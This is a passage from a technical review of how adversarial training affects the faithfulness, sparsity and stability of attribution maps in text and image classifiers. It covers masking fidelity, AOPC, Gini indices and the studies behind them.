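The limits also differ between trained classifiers. On the same short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. Rescaling often changed the ranking of models but mostly preserved the ranking of attribution methods within a model. For comprehensiveness on AG's News, the Kendall correlation between the rankings before and after rescaling was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods.

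Edin and colleagues list eleven published studies that compare unscaled scores across models, including some on training for robustness, and suggest that the findings of these studies may need re-evaluation. They recommend rescaling even for two models that differ only in random seed, although their twelve classifiers include no such pair. The search takes about a minute for a 100-word text on BERT, and much longer on AG's News, where it had to keep 1,000 candidate orders at each step instead of five. Rescaling also does not solve the problem of erratic model output on masked texts, because the limits are calculated from that output and would be erratic too.

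*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* gives a counterexample with BERT. Adding a detector for incomplete texts raised the comprehensiveness of attention scores from 0.18 to 0.89 on a set of film reviews, while predictions and attributions on complete reviews stayed essentially the same.

### Masking until the prediction changes

The largest test of the premise on adversarially trained text classifiers comes from Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Faithful to Whom?*, which they later revised as *Robust Infidelity*. Their score, masking fidelity, does not fix the number of words to remove. They rank the words of a text by IG, replace them one at a time with the unknown-word token, most important first, and stop when the predicted class changes. If text $k$ has $N_k$ tokens and the prediction changes after $C_k$ of them, then over $K$ texts

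$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{C_k}{N_k}$$

A 20-token text whose prediction changes after five masks contributes 0.75. If the prediction never changes, the text contributes zero.

Some predictions never change as words are removed. One of their classifiers labels "The beautiful images and solemn words" positive with 99.1% confidence. IG ranks "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" highest, which seems reasonable, and masking them one after another lowers the confidence to 97.6%, 96.4% and 71.7%. Masking two more words raises it to 86.0% and then 94.8%, with only "words" left. Deleting the five words instead of masking them also leaves the label positive, with 94.6% confidence for "words" alone. The fidelity for this text is zero, the lowest possible, although IG ranked the most important words highest.

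Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *TCAB*, published classifiers for several tasks, along with altered texts that fooled them. Crothers and colleagues used eight of these classifiers, a BERT and a RoBERTa for each of four datasets. The datasets are SST-2, tweets about climate change in three classes, and two sets of comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, one from Wikipedia talk pages and one from the news-site platform Civil Comments. The first two numbers in each row below come from Crothers and colleagues. The last is the fidelity divided by the share of texts whose prediction changed, which gives the average fidelity for those texts alone.

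| Model and dataset | Fidelity | Texts that never changed class | Fidelity on the other texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 49.1% | 35.0% | 76% |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 45.5% | 35.5% | 71% |
| BERT, climate | 67.8% | 5.5% | 72% |
| RoBERTa, climate | 72.2% | 14.0% | 84% |
| BERT, Wikipedia | 30.4% | 9.0% | 33% |
| RoBERTa, Wikipedia | 11.8% | 86.0% | 84% |
| BERT, Civil Comments | 10.3% | 88.0% | 86% |
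| RoBERTa, Civil Comments | 5.0% | 94.0% | 83% |

The two Wikipedia classifiers have similar F1 scores, 90.3 and 90.7. BERT's fidelity is more than twice RoBERTa's, but only because 86% of RoBERTa's predictions never changed. Where predictions did change, it took masking 16% of the tokens for RoBERTa and 67% for BERT.

A likely explanation is the label that each model gives to a fully masked text. Fully masked texts of the same length look identical to the classifier, so they must all get the same label. Texts that started with that label never have to change, while all the others must change at some point during masking. About 91% of the Wikipedia validation comments are non-toxic. RoBERTa's 86% fits a model that labels a fully masked comment non-toxic, and BERT's 9% fits one that labels it toxic. If so, the gap in fidelity between the two models mostly reflects how they label fully masked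 comments, which are not the comments that people need explained. This is an inference, because Crothers and colleagues do not report these labels.

They themselves give two reasons against comparing models by masking. One is that masked texts lie outside the training data. To show this, they averaged the token vectors in each network's second-to-last layer and tracked how the average over a whole dataset moved as they masked words. With half the tokens masked in Wikipedia comments, the cosine similarity to the unmasked average fell by 0.40 for BERT and 0.15 for RoBERTa. The masked texts also became more alike. In SST-2, where their sample averaged 12 tokens per text, masking just two tokens visibly moved texts away from the originals in a two-dimensional projection.

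Crothers and colleagues suggest that the smaller shift may explain why RoBERTa's predictions on Wikipedia comments so rarely changed. The other datasets don't support such a simple link. BERT's vectors moved by 0.30 on Civil Comments, where 88% of its predictions never changed, and by only 0.15 on SST-2, where 35% never changed.

Their other reason is that the score penalises a kind of robustness. Removing words from an inoffensive comment rarely makes it toxic, so a classifier that keeps predicting "non-toxic" is right, but its masking fidelity is zero. Masking can also act as an attack. In a news item about a recall vote in Venezuela, replacing "vote" with "election" changed BERT's label from world news to business, and so did masking "vote". A classifier that kept its label after both changes would be better, but its fidelity would be lower.

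### Thirty-two adversarially trained classifiers

Crothers and colleagues then trained 32 more models, one for each combination of the two encoders, four datasets and four attacks. DeepWordBug and HotFlip alter characters, while TextFooler and Genetic replace words. Half of each training set was ordinary text and half was text altered by the attack. They tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs for each. Fidelity on unaltered text was:

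| Model and dataset | Before | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | Genetic | HotFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 49.1 | 49.9 | 45.4 | 46.4 | 47.9 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 47.6 | 42.0 | 47.7 |
| BERT, climate | 67.8 | 65.8 | 69.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 |
| RoBERTa, climate | 72.2 | 72.4 | 68.8 | 72.3 | 69.7 |
| BERT, Wikipedia | 30.4 | 64.3 | 62.8 | 41.2 | 62.4 |
| RoBERTa, Wikipedia | 11.8 | 51.4 | 47.4 | 28.0 | 61.3 |
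| BERT, Civil Comments | 10.3 | 80.5 | 47.6 | 41.7 | 32.1 |
| RoBERTa, Civil Comments | 5.0 | 84.6 | 77.0 | 60.3 | 86.9 |

Crothers and colleagues also measured fidelity on the altered texts. Before adversarial training, it was higher than on unaltered text in 29 of the 32 combinations. Successful attacks tend to change a few words that the prediction then depends on, so IG ranks those words highly, and masking them soon restores the original label. After training, fidelity on the altered texts rose in 13 combinations and fell in 19. They conclude that adversarial training has no consistent effect on fidelity across datasets, contrary to what Yoo and Qi's small experiments had suggested.

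That is true of the table as a whole, but the results on unaltered text show a clear pattern that the paper does not mention. Fidelity rose in all 16 toxicity cases, by between 11 and 82 points. In the 16 sentiment and climate cases, it always changed by less than four points, rising in seven and falling in nine, as one would expect if the training had no effect.

Something other than robustness to masking seems to have raised fidelity in the toxicity results. If adversarial training had made these classifiers robust to masking as well as to the attacks, fidelity should have fallen, by the argument about inoffensive comments. The results therefore shouldn't be read as a success for adversarial training.

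One hypothesis is class balance. For the toxicity datasets, Asthana and colleagues attacked only toxic comments that the classifier had recognised, because few attackers would want an innocent comment flagged. The altered half of each training set was therefore probably all toxic. Toxic comments make up 9.6% of the Wikipedia data and 8% of Civil Comments, so if the unaltered half kept its usual balance, the toxic share rose to about 55%. Every garbled comment in training would then be toxic, so a classifier could learn to treat strange-looking text, such as a half-masked comment, as toxic. The attacks on SST-2 and the climate tweets covered every class, so they should have shifted the balance much less.

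If the hypothesis is right, non-toxic comments should change class quickly under masking, and altered toxic comments should hardly ever change. The table shows this pattern for the RoBERTa model trained on HotFlip attacks on Civil Comments, which has a fidelity of 86.9 on ordinary comments, most of which are non-toxic, and 1.0 on altered ones. Across the 16 toxicity models, the correlation between the two scores is −0.82. Some models fit the hypothesis less well. After training on TextFooler attacks, the BERT model for Civil Comments scored 47.6 on ordinary comments and 80.7 on altered ones, so both kinds often changed class, which a bias toward predicting "toxic" can't explain by itself.

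The datasets also differ in how often the altered texts kept their original label. When Asthana and colleagues asked people to judge a sample, about 81% of the altered comments in the two toxicity sets had kept it, compared with only about half of the film-review sentences and climate tweets. One attack had changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic". Adversarial training on the film reviews and climate tweets therefore teaches the wrong label about half the time, which might be why it had no visible effect on those datasets. But wrong labels don't explain why the two toxicity scores move in opposite directions, so class balance seems the better guess.

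A control model trained on the same class mix, but with unaltered toxic comments in place of the attacks, would settle much of this. If its fidelity rose as much, the attacks would not explain the increase. It would also help to report fidelity separately for toxic and non-toxic predictions, and to include a random ranking, which the table lacks. If a random ranking's fidelity on Civil Comments also rose from near zero to 80, the increase could not be evidence about IG.

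### How different two ordinary models can be

A comparison of training methods also has to account for differences between models trained the same way. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in random seed, using four encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and a distilled version of each) and four datasets (financial headlines, SST-2, IMDB, and biographies labelled with 28 professions). The two classifiers in each pair agreed on 88% to 98% of their predictions.

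The models agreed much less in their attributions. On texts where their predictions matched, the Jaccard overlap between the top quarter of tokens under IG averaged 0.56 (about 72% of the top tokens shared) and ranged from 0.35 (about half shared) to 0.82. In one example using gradient saliency, both models in a pair labelled an SST-2 sentence about "a deftly wrought suspense yarn" positive, but their top six tokens had only "at" and "yarn" in common. The seed affected only the small classification layers on top of the encoder, which started from the same pre-trained weights each time. A fresh pre-training run might well produce larger differences.

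An ordinary model and an adversarially trained one may rely on different words, so their attributions can differ and still both be faithful. But differences in their attributions can also have causes other than the training method.

*Robust Infidelity* cites Zafar and colleagues for the claim that near-identical models can get dramatically different faithfulness scores, but this goes beyond what they measured. They report the share of tokens to be masked, which is one minus masking fidelity, for only one trained model in each pair, so their paper doesn't show how much the score varies between seeds. It does show how much the score varies between encoders of similar accuracy. On a given dataset, IG's score differed by 7 to 12 points between the best and worst encoders. Even the score of a random ranking, which contains no information about any model, differed by 4 to 8 points.

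Sampling error also makes it harder to compare two models' scores. Crothers and colleagues used 200 texts for each combination of encoder and dataset, or 1,600 in total. For BERT on SST-2, 35% of the texts score zero and the rest average 76, which implies a standard deviation of at least 36 points across texts and a standard error of at least 2.5 points. Two models scored on separate samples of that size would need to differ by about seven points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Scoring both on the same texts would lower that threshold.

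When there is only one training run per method, a reasonable rule is to ignore differences in masking fidelity below about ten points. The sentiment and climate changes are all well below that threshold. The toxicity changes all exceed it, which shows that those models really changed but not that their explanations improved. AOPC and comprehensiveness use different scales and need their own thresholds, without which A2T's small gains are hard to interpret. The best way to set a threshold would be to train several ordinary copies from different seeds, subtract the score of a random ranking from every model's score, and require the adversarially trained copies to fall outside the ordinary copies' range.

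Zafar and colleagues also scored models whose top layers had random weights. On the biographies, such a BERT model was right 3% of the time, against 86% for the trained one. Its predictions were also easier to change. With tokens masked in random order, changing a prediction took 25% of tokens, against 51% for the trained model. With tokens masked in the order IG ranked them, it took 17%, against 24%. Under the hidden premise that a lower percentage means more faithful explanations, the untrained model's explanations would wrongly count as more faithful.

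### Retraining, masked fine-tuning and planted words

Retraining is one way to keep masked texts from being unfamiliar to the classifier. ROAR (Remove and Retrain) masks the top-ranked words throughout the dataset, trains a new classifier on the masked texts and measures how much worse it performs. A later version, Recursive ROAR, recomputes the attribution after each round of masking, so it can also mask words that become important only once their near-duplicates are gone.

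*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) describes the disadvantages of retraining. It takes a lot of computation, and it leaks the correct label because the choice of words to mask can reveal the class. It also tests a new model instead of the one that made the predictions. This last objection is serious for adversarial training, because a classifier retrained in the ordinary way would no longer have the property under study. The nearest thing to an application is the FRESH test of REGEX, which is open to the same objection.

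Madsen and colleagues propose masked fine-tuning, which adds masked texts to the training data so that masked inputs are in-distribution during evaluation. Half of every mini-batch stays intact, and each text in the other half is masked at its own random rate between 0% and 100%. They tested this with RoBERTa on 16 datasets and found no loss of performance on complete texts, although training took roughly twice as many epochs and sometimes failed to converge on two synthetic reasoning tasks. On fully masked texts, ordinarily fine-tuned models did worse than always guessing the most common class, while models with masked fine-tuning matched that baseline. In a statistical test of the networks' internal vectors, masked texts were consistently in-distribution only after masked fine-tuning.

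They score an attribution by masking the top-ranked tokens in steps, recomputing the attribution each time, and measuring the area between the resulting performance curve and the curve for random masking. They trained with five seeds, so they can report the variation between runs, which Zafar and colleagues could not. On SST-2, the average area was 13.7 points for IG without signs (95% interval about ±0.8) and 31.8 points for IG with signs (about ±2.5). For a comparison between two single runs, the uncertainty would be about three times as large, or ±2.5 and ±8 points.

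Madsen and colleagues compared masked with plain fine-tuning and did not include adversarial training. A fair test would give both classifiers the masked half-batches and only one of them adversarial examples. This test would answer a slightly different question, though, because masked fine-tuning changes the model and trains it to be robust to missing words. The toxicity problem would also remain, since the right response to a blank comment is still the majority label, and the scores would still depend on how many words a model uses.

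Testing with planted words avoids masking. Bastings and colleagues compared attribution methods using artificial tokens that determine the label. Such tokens also suit a comparison of training methods unusually well, because attributions for both models should rank the same token first. One would plant the token in the training data, train one classifier normally and one adversarially, and count how often each model's attribution ranks the token first. Before counting, one would have to swap the token in test texts and check that both models' predictions change accordingly. The training attack would also have to leave the token unchanged. Otherwise, the adversarially trained classifier would learn to rely on it less, and a lower rank would be correct.

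However, the result applies only to planted tokens. Bastings and colleagues found that a method's faithfulness depends on the model and the task, so a classifier's attributions may reliably identify an artificial token but still be poor for the ordinary words of a film review.

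## Why robust image classifiers have cleaner saliency maps

Adversarial training visibly changes the saliency maps of image classifiers. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained networks on handwritten digits, small photographs and Restricted ImageNet, then plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel. The gradients looked like noise for ordinary networks but traced the edges of the object for adversarially trained ones. They only scaled and clipped the gradients for display, whereas earlier researchers had needed special techniques to get readable maps from ordinary networks.

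They suggest that adversarial training makes a network insensitive to small pixel changes that people also ignore, so its remaining sensitivities are more like ours. They call these experiments "only exploratory".

Later work showed that the effect also occurs without strong adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found it with randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its predictions over noisy copies of the input. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports it after adversarial training so weak that the networks gained little robustness. Conversely, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, found that training networks to have perceptually aligned gradients made them more robust.

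Much of the early evidence was visual, as *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out. Explaining the effect required something to measure.

### Alignment between the image and its gradient

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measure how closely a saliency map resembles the image. If $x$ is the list of pixel values and $g$ is the gradient of the predicted class's score, the alignment is

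$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x \cdot g|}{\|g\|}$$

It is zero when the two are perpendicular and largest when the map is proportional to the image.

For a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin, alignment equals the distance to the decision boundary. Such a classifier predicts the class from the sign of $x \cdot z$, where the weights $z$ are fixed, so $g = z$ everywhere.

1. Adding a shift $e$ to the image changes the score by $e \cdot z$.
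2. A shift of length $r$ changes the score by at most $r\|z\|$, which happens when $e$ is parallel to $z$.
3. To reach the boundary, the change must cancel the whole score, so the shortest sufficient shift has length $r = |x \cdot z| / \|z\|$.
4. Since $g = z$, this is $\alpha(x)$.

A two-pixel image $x = (3, 4)$ is at distance 3 from the boundary of a linear classifier with weights $(1, 0)$. With weights $(3, 4)$, the distance is 5, the maximum. The weights therefore have to look like the image to keep it as far from the boundary as possible.

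The distance and the alignment are no longer equal when the score includes a constant term. With weights $(1, 0)$ and a constant of 7, the distance is 10 but the alignment is still 3. Deep networks have many such constants and are also nonlinear.

Etmann and colleagues tested the relation between robustness and alignment on networks made robust by penalizing the gradient's length, not by adversarial training. Median alignment rose with median robustness on both ImageNet photographs and MNIST digits, but levelled off on MNIST. Within a single MNIST network, images further from the decision boundary had higher alignment. Within an ImageNet network, distance from the boundary and alignment had no visible relation, which they attribute to the network being much less linear.

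The linear derivation can't explain the most striking part of the finding, that saliency maps outline the particular object in each image, because a linear classifier has the same gradient for every image. Alignment also depends on the pixel encoding. If black is 0, black pixels add nothing to $x \cdot g$, even where the network relies on those pixels being black. Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment with interpretability.

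### Smaller weights for weakly useful features

A toy problem from Tsipras and colleagues shows why a robust classifier might use fewer features. One feature matches the label 95% of the time. There are also, say, 10,000 weak features, each shifted towards the correct label by 0.04 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that averages the weak features is right more than 99% of the time, but an attacker who moves each of them by 0.08 towards the wrong label reduces its accuracy to below 1%. Adversarial training produces a classifier that relies only on the strong feature and is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. Its saliency map highlights that single feature, whereas the ordinary classifier's map is spread faintly across all the weak ones.

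Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, give a general argument for one-layer models. The label $y$ is 1 or −1, and the loss is $h(-y\, w \cdot x)$, where $h$ is convex and never decreases. The attacker can change each feature by up to $\epsilon$.

1. The worst change moves each feature by $\epsilon$ against the label, so $\delta_i = -y\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$.
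2. The loss becomes $h(\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| - y\, w \cdot x)$.
3. With a learning rate of 1, a step of gradient descent changes $w_i$ by $h' \cdot (y x_i - \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(w_i))$.
4. Let $a_i$ be the average of $y x_i$, which measures how strongly the feature goes with the label. If the feature is independent of the others given the label, a positive weight changes on average by at most $\bar{h}'(a_i - \epsilon)$, where $\bar{h}'$ is the average slope of the loss.

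With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a feature of strength 0.5 can keep gaining weight, while one of strength 0.04 loses it. In ordinary training, $\epsilon$ is zero and both can gain weight. In a one-layer model, a feature with no weight gets an IG score of zero, so sparse weights produce sparse attributions.

The argument depends on limiting the change to each feature separately. If the limit is instead on the total length of the shift, as in the text experiments of Miyato and colleagues, step 2 has $\epsilon\|w\|_2$ in place of the sum. The pull on each weight is then proportional to its size and shrinks as the weight approaches zero, so weak features need not disappear. Consistent with this, *Robust Explainability* (2021) reports that in image networks, training with a limit on total length was better at emphasising important features, while training with a limit per pixel was better at identifying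 unimportant ones.

Chalasani and colleagues measured sparsity by the Gini index, which is 0 when all features have equal scores and close to 1 when one feature has nearly all the credit. They compared adversarial training with L1 regularisation, which adds a penalty on the sum of absolute weights to the ordinary loss. Relative to ordinary training, the results for IG were:

| Dataset | Adversarial: rise in Gini | Adversarial: accuracy lost | L1: rise in Gini | L1: accuracy lost |
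|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

Mushroom and Spambase are tabular datasets, and their models are logistic regressions, which the proof covers. For these models, L1 regularisation makes saliency maps about as sparse as adversarial training does. The proof does not cover the image models, which are deep networks, and for these only adversarial training makes the maps much sparser. Sparse maps in deep networks therefore probably don't come from sparse weights alone.

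### Directions in which real images do not vary

Almost any random grid of pixels looks like static, so realistic images fill only a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all grids. A small step along this surface from a photograph gives another plausible picture, such as one with the subject's head slightly turned, while a small step off it adds speckle. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) argues that robust networks stop responding to the speckle.

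They split the gradient into a part along the surface and a perpendicular part, $g = g_{on} + g_{off}$. Very small random noise $u$ changes the output by about $g \cdot u$, and the square of this averages out to a multiple of $\|g\|^2$. If only the off-surface part of the noise remains, the average is the same multiple of $\|g_{off}\|^2$. Hence

$$\frac{\text{response to off-surface noise}}{\text{response to all noise}} = \frac{\|g_{off}\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

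If $g_{on}$ has length 3 and $g_{off}$ has length 4, the ratio is 16/25, and most of the map is speckle. If training shortens $g_{off}$ to 1, the ratio falls to 1/10, and the map shows mostly changes a real image could undergo.

Robust training does not distinguish between the two parts, but it should shrink $g_{off}$ more than $g_{on}$. A classifier has to respond to differences between real images to predict their labels, so shrinking $g_{on}$ raises the classification loss, while shrinking $g_{off}$ does not. Srinivas and colleagues argue for this but do not prove it, and they rely on experiments for support.

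For CIFAR-10, they estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. Networks with little or no robust training responded more to off-surface noise than to on-surface noise. Stronger training at first reduced only the off-surface response. Beyond a certain strength, it also reduced the on-surface response, and accuracy fell steeply. Three kinds of robust training produced the same pattern.

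They judged the maps by their similarity to gradients from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Similarity was highest for networks of intermediate robustness, so making a network more robust does not always make its map cleaner. However, this comparison measures how much a gradient looks like an image, not whether it highlights what the classifier used.

### Gains and losses in a 2026 experiment

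*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) measured several properties at once, using the same settings for ordinary and adversarial training on each dataset. The study scored 1,000 test images each from Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, using only images that every version of the network classified correctly.

| Dataset and method | Gini: ordinary | Gini: adversarial | ROS: ordinary | ROS: adversarial | AOPC: ordinary | AOPC: adversarial |
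|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, gradient | 0.54 | 0.74 | 11.03 | 13.12 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST, IG | 0.77 | 0.83 | 7.26 | 9.19 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 0.49 | 0.68 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, IG | 0.61 | 0.71 | 4.25 | 4.48 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| ImageNette, gradient | 0.51 | 0.53 | 2.74 | 2.88 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette, IG | 0.63 | 0.66 | 5.56 | 5.60 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

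Adversarial training made every set of maps sparser and also steadier when random noise left the predicted class unchanged. It lowered accuracy by about ten points on the first two datasets and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette.

It also worsened relative output stability (ROS) in all six rows. Agarwal and colleagues define ROS as the relative change in the map divided by the change in the class scores, measured at the nearby image where this ratio is highest. Lower values are better. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that explanations can fluctuate even when the outputs barely change.

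Part of this loss may come from the measure. ROS divides the map's relative change by the change in class scores, which is smaller in an adversarially trained network. If the map's relative change falls from 0.20 to 0.15 and the change in scores falls from 0.10 to 0.05, ROS rises from 2 to 3, although the map is steadier. ROS also divides each pixel's change by its original value, so a change from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as one from 0.5 to 1. This makes sparse maps look unstable because they have many near-zero pixels.

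But ROS differences between equally sparse and robust networks are harder to dismiss. Bhusal and colleagues added a block to the adversarially trained networks that blurs an early layer's output. This improved ROS in all six cases with almost no change in sparsity, though in most cases ROS remained slightly worse than with ordinary training. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2025) describes a trade-off between stability and fidelity in SmoothGrad, which smooths the map itself instead of the network.

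### Clean maps and faithful maps

The main objection to all this work is that a clean map need not be a faithful one. On Fashion-MNIST, gradient maps became much sparser under adversarial training while their AOPC went from 0.22 to 0.21. (AOPC comparisons between models are unreliable anyway, as the linear examples of Edin and colleagues showed.)

People may trust a less accurate network more when its saliency maps are cleaner. Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement with "I trust the model's classification" averaged 2.02 for ordinary networks, 3.08 for adversarially trained ones and 3.14 for adversarially trained ones with added blurring. The adversarially trained networks made about twice as many errors on ordinary images as the ordinary networks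 did.

Srinivas and colleagues cite a 2018 set of sanity checks, which found that some methods, such as Guided Backpropagation, produce striking maps with little connection to the model. A plain gradient can't fail in that way, but adversarial training changes the network, so the clean map describes a different classifier. In the toy problem with 10,000 weak features, the ordinary classifier's faint, cluttered map is correct, and the robust classifier's single bright spot would be a false explanation of the ordinary classifier.

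An experiment with a planted feature is more favourable to robust networks. Srinivas and colleagues added the letter "A" to MNIST images, where it carried no information about the digit, and then put noise on either the letter or the digit. The ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and this difference was much larger in the adversarially trained network. A saliency map of the robust network that leaves out the letter is therefore accurate. The experiment does not test whether a clean map would reveal a shortcut, because the planted letter did not predict the label.

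In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) trained a network to classify skin lesions and judged its saliency maps by eye. Adversarial training made the maps sharper and concentrated them on the lesion, but some highlighted hairs or dark regions, which the researchers list as failures of the maps. If the network did use the hairs as a shortcut, however, the maps correctly showed a flaw in the network. Visual inspection cannot determine whether the fault lies in the map or the network.

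### Which assumptions hold for a sentence

| Explanation | What the input must be like | Does a sentence qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | A grid that people can view, so that a gradient resembling the input is readable | No |
| Sparsity | Separate features, each of which can change slightly | Yes for the coordinates of word vectors, no for words |
| Off-manifold robustness | A continuous space in which real inputs form a smooth surface | The embedding space is continuous, but real sentences are isolated points in it |

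For text, even perfect alignment would be useless to a reader. If the gradient at every word were the same multiple $c$ of the word's vector, gradient times input would give each word a score of $c\|x_i\|^2$, which ranks the words only by vector length.

In text classifiers, the sparsity carries over to embedding coordinates, but a reader wants a short list of words. Suppose training changes the weights of the earlier toy classifier from $(2, -1)$ to $(2, 0)$. The weights are sparser, but every word's saliency falls from 3 to 2, so the map is as flat as before. Sparse weights do shorten the list of words for Spambase, where most features are the frequencies of particular words in an e-mail and a zero weight removes a word from every explanation, but BERT-type classifiers don't take such input. Word-substitution training doesn't fit the argument either, since it leaves most words unchanged.

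The off-manifold argument applies only if some directions lead from one real input to another nearby, and isolated points have no such directions. Treating all combinations of word vectors as the surface doesn't solve this. BERT-base has about 30,000 vocabulary vectors with 768 coordinates each, more than enough to cover every direction, so nothing would lie off the surface. The directions towards plausible substitutes are a closer counterpart, and Barham and Feizi restrict their shifts to directions like these. If a classifier responded mainly along those directions, its gradients would describe the effects of real edits, though the substitutes may be too far away for the gradients to predict those effects well.

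## Whether adversarially trained text classifiers have cleaner maps

Adversarially trained image classifiers have visibly cleaner saliency maps because the gradient traces the edges of an object instead of looking like static. Word scores have no edges or shapes, so readers can't judge them by eye in the same way. If the scores for "great cast, dull plot" are 2.5, 0.1, −2.2 and −0.2, a coloured display of them would look just as tidy if they were wrong.

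For text, "cleaner" therefore needs another meaning. Researchers have used it and similar terms, such as "clearer" and "more interpretable", for three properties: scores that concentrate on a few words, scores that match the words people mark as reasons, and training perturbations that a person can read as changes in wording.

### Concentration on a few words

The Gini index works for words as well as for pixels. If $v_i$ is the absolute score of word $i$ and the text has $n$ words, then

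$$G(v) = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |v_i - v_j|}{2n \sum_i v_i}$$

Entropy measures much the same thing, but it increases as the score is spread more evenly across words. If $p_i$ is a word's share of the total score, the entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, which is zero when one word has the whole score and $\log_2 n$ when all $n$ words have equal shares.

For "great cast, dull plot", gradient saliency gives every word a score of 3, so the Gini index is 0 and the entropy is 2 bits, its maximum. Gradient times input gives a Gini index of 0.46 and an entropy of 1.32 bits for the same classifier and text. A study that reported only "the Gini index of the model" would therefore leave out the most important detail, the attribution method.

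Text length also affects the Gini index, which is $1 - k/n$ if $k$ of $n$ words share the attribution equally and the rest have none. Programs for BERT-type models often pad short texts with filler tokens, whose attributions are zero. A perfectly even map of a 20-word sentence would have a Gini index of 0.96 if someone counted all 512 positions. Chalasani and colleagues faced a similar problem with MNIST, where most pixels are black and even an ordinary network's attributions look sparse, so they compared increases over the ordinary network instead of absolute levels.

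No one appears to have published such a comparison for an adversarially trained neural text classifier as of 2026. The nearest result is still the one on Spambase, from logistic regression on word frequencies. For images, *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) compares attribution maps from CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, with maps from adversarially robust versions of it. When the maps were reduced to coarser resolutions, the Gini index stayed fairly constant for CLIP but changed more for the robust versions. Which model's maps look sparser may therefore depend on the size of the unit, which in text could be a word piece, a word or a phrase.

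As in the sparsity argument for images, the effect should depend on how the training limits its shifts. If it limits each coordinate, the penalty is roughly proportional to the map's total saliency, so it is the same for word scores of (3, 3) and (6, 0). If it limits the overall length of the shift, and each word has one coordinate, the penalty is roughly proportional to the length of the score vector, which is about 4.2 for (3, 3) and 6 for (6, 0). For a given total saliency, training with a limit on overall length therefore favours the more even map.

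Training can also produce concentrated maps without an adversary. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) adds the Gini index of the attributions to the training objective as a reward for concentration.

### A review that turns on a phrase

Concentration is a doubtful goal when the sentiment rests on several words together. Take the review "not nearly as bad as I feared" and an invented classifier with the output

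$$f = -2b + 3nb$$

where $b$ is 1 if the text contains "bad" and $n$ is 1 if it contains "not". The output is 1 for this review, so the label is positive. With "bad" alone it would be −2, and with "not" alone it would be 0.

IG, with a baseline in which both words are absent, gives "not" a score of 1.5, "bad" a score of −0.5 and the other five words zero. The map is very concentrated, with a Gini index of 0.79 out of a possible 0.86 for seven words, but it is misleading. "Not" has no effect unless "bad" is present, and "bad" is strongly negative on its own, yet a reader of the map would conclude that "not" is strongly positive and "bad" hardly matters. The scores are correct by IG's rules, but one number per word can't show that two words work together.

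A classifier that ignored "not" and computed $f = -2b$ would have an even cleaner map, but its label would be wrong. All the credit would go to "bad", and the Gini index would reach its maximum of 0.86. A map that gave all seven words the same score would show a reader that the phrase matters as a whole, but its Gini index would be 0.

In longer texts, the index is nearly the same whether a map marks the whole phrase or only one word of it. In a 100-word review, a map that marks all seven words equally scores 0.93, and one that marks a single word scores 0.99.

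### Agreement with the words people mark

A person asked to mark the evidence in that review would probably mark the whole phrase. Researchers call such marks rationales, and plausibility measures compare an attribution with them.

A more concentrated map can score worse on token F1, which compares the words highlighted in the map with the words people marked. Precision is the share of highlighted words that people also marked, recall is the share of marked words that are highlighted, and F1 is their harmonic mean. If people mark all seven words of a sentence and the map highlights only "not" and "bad", precision is 1, recall is 2/7 and F1 is 0.44.

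Token F1 requires a rule for how many words to select. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) avoids this because it summarizes precision across all levels of recall. A random ranking has an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of words that people marked, so 0.3 is good if they marked 5% of the words but no better than chance if they marked 30%.

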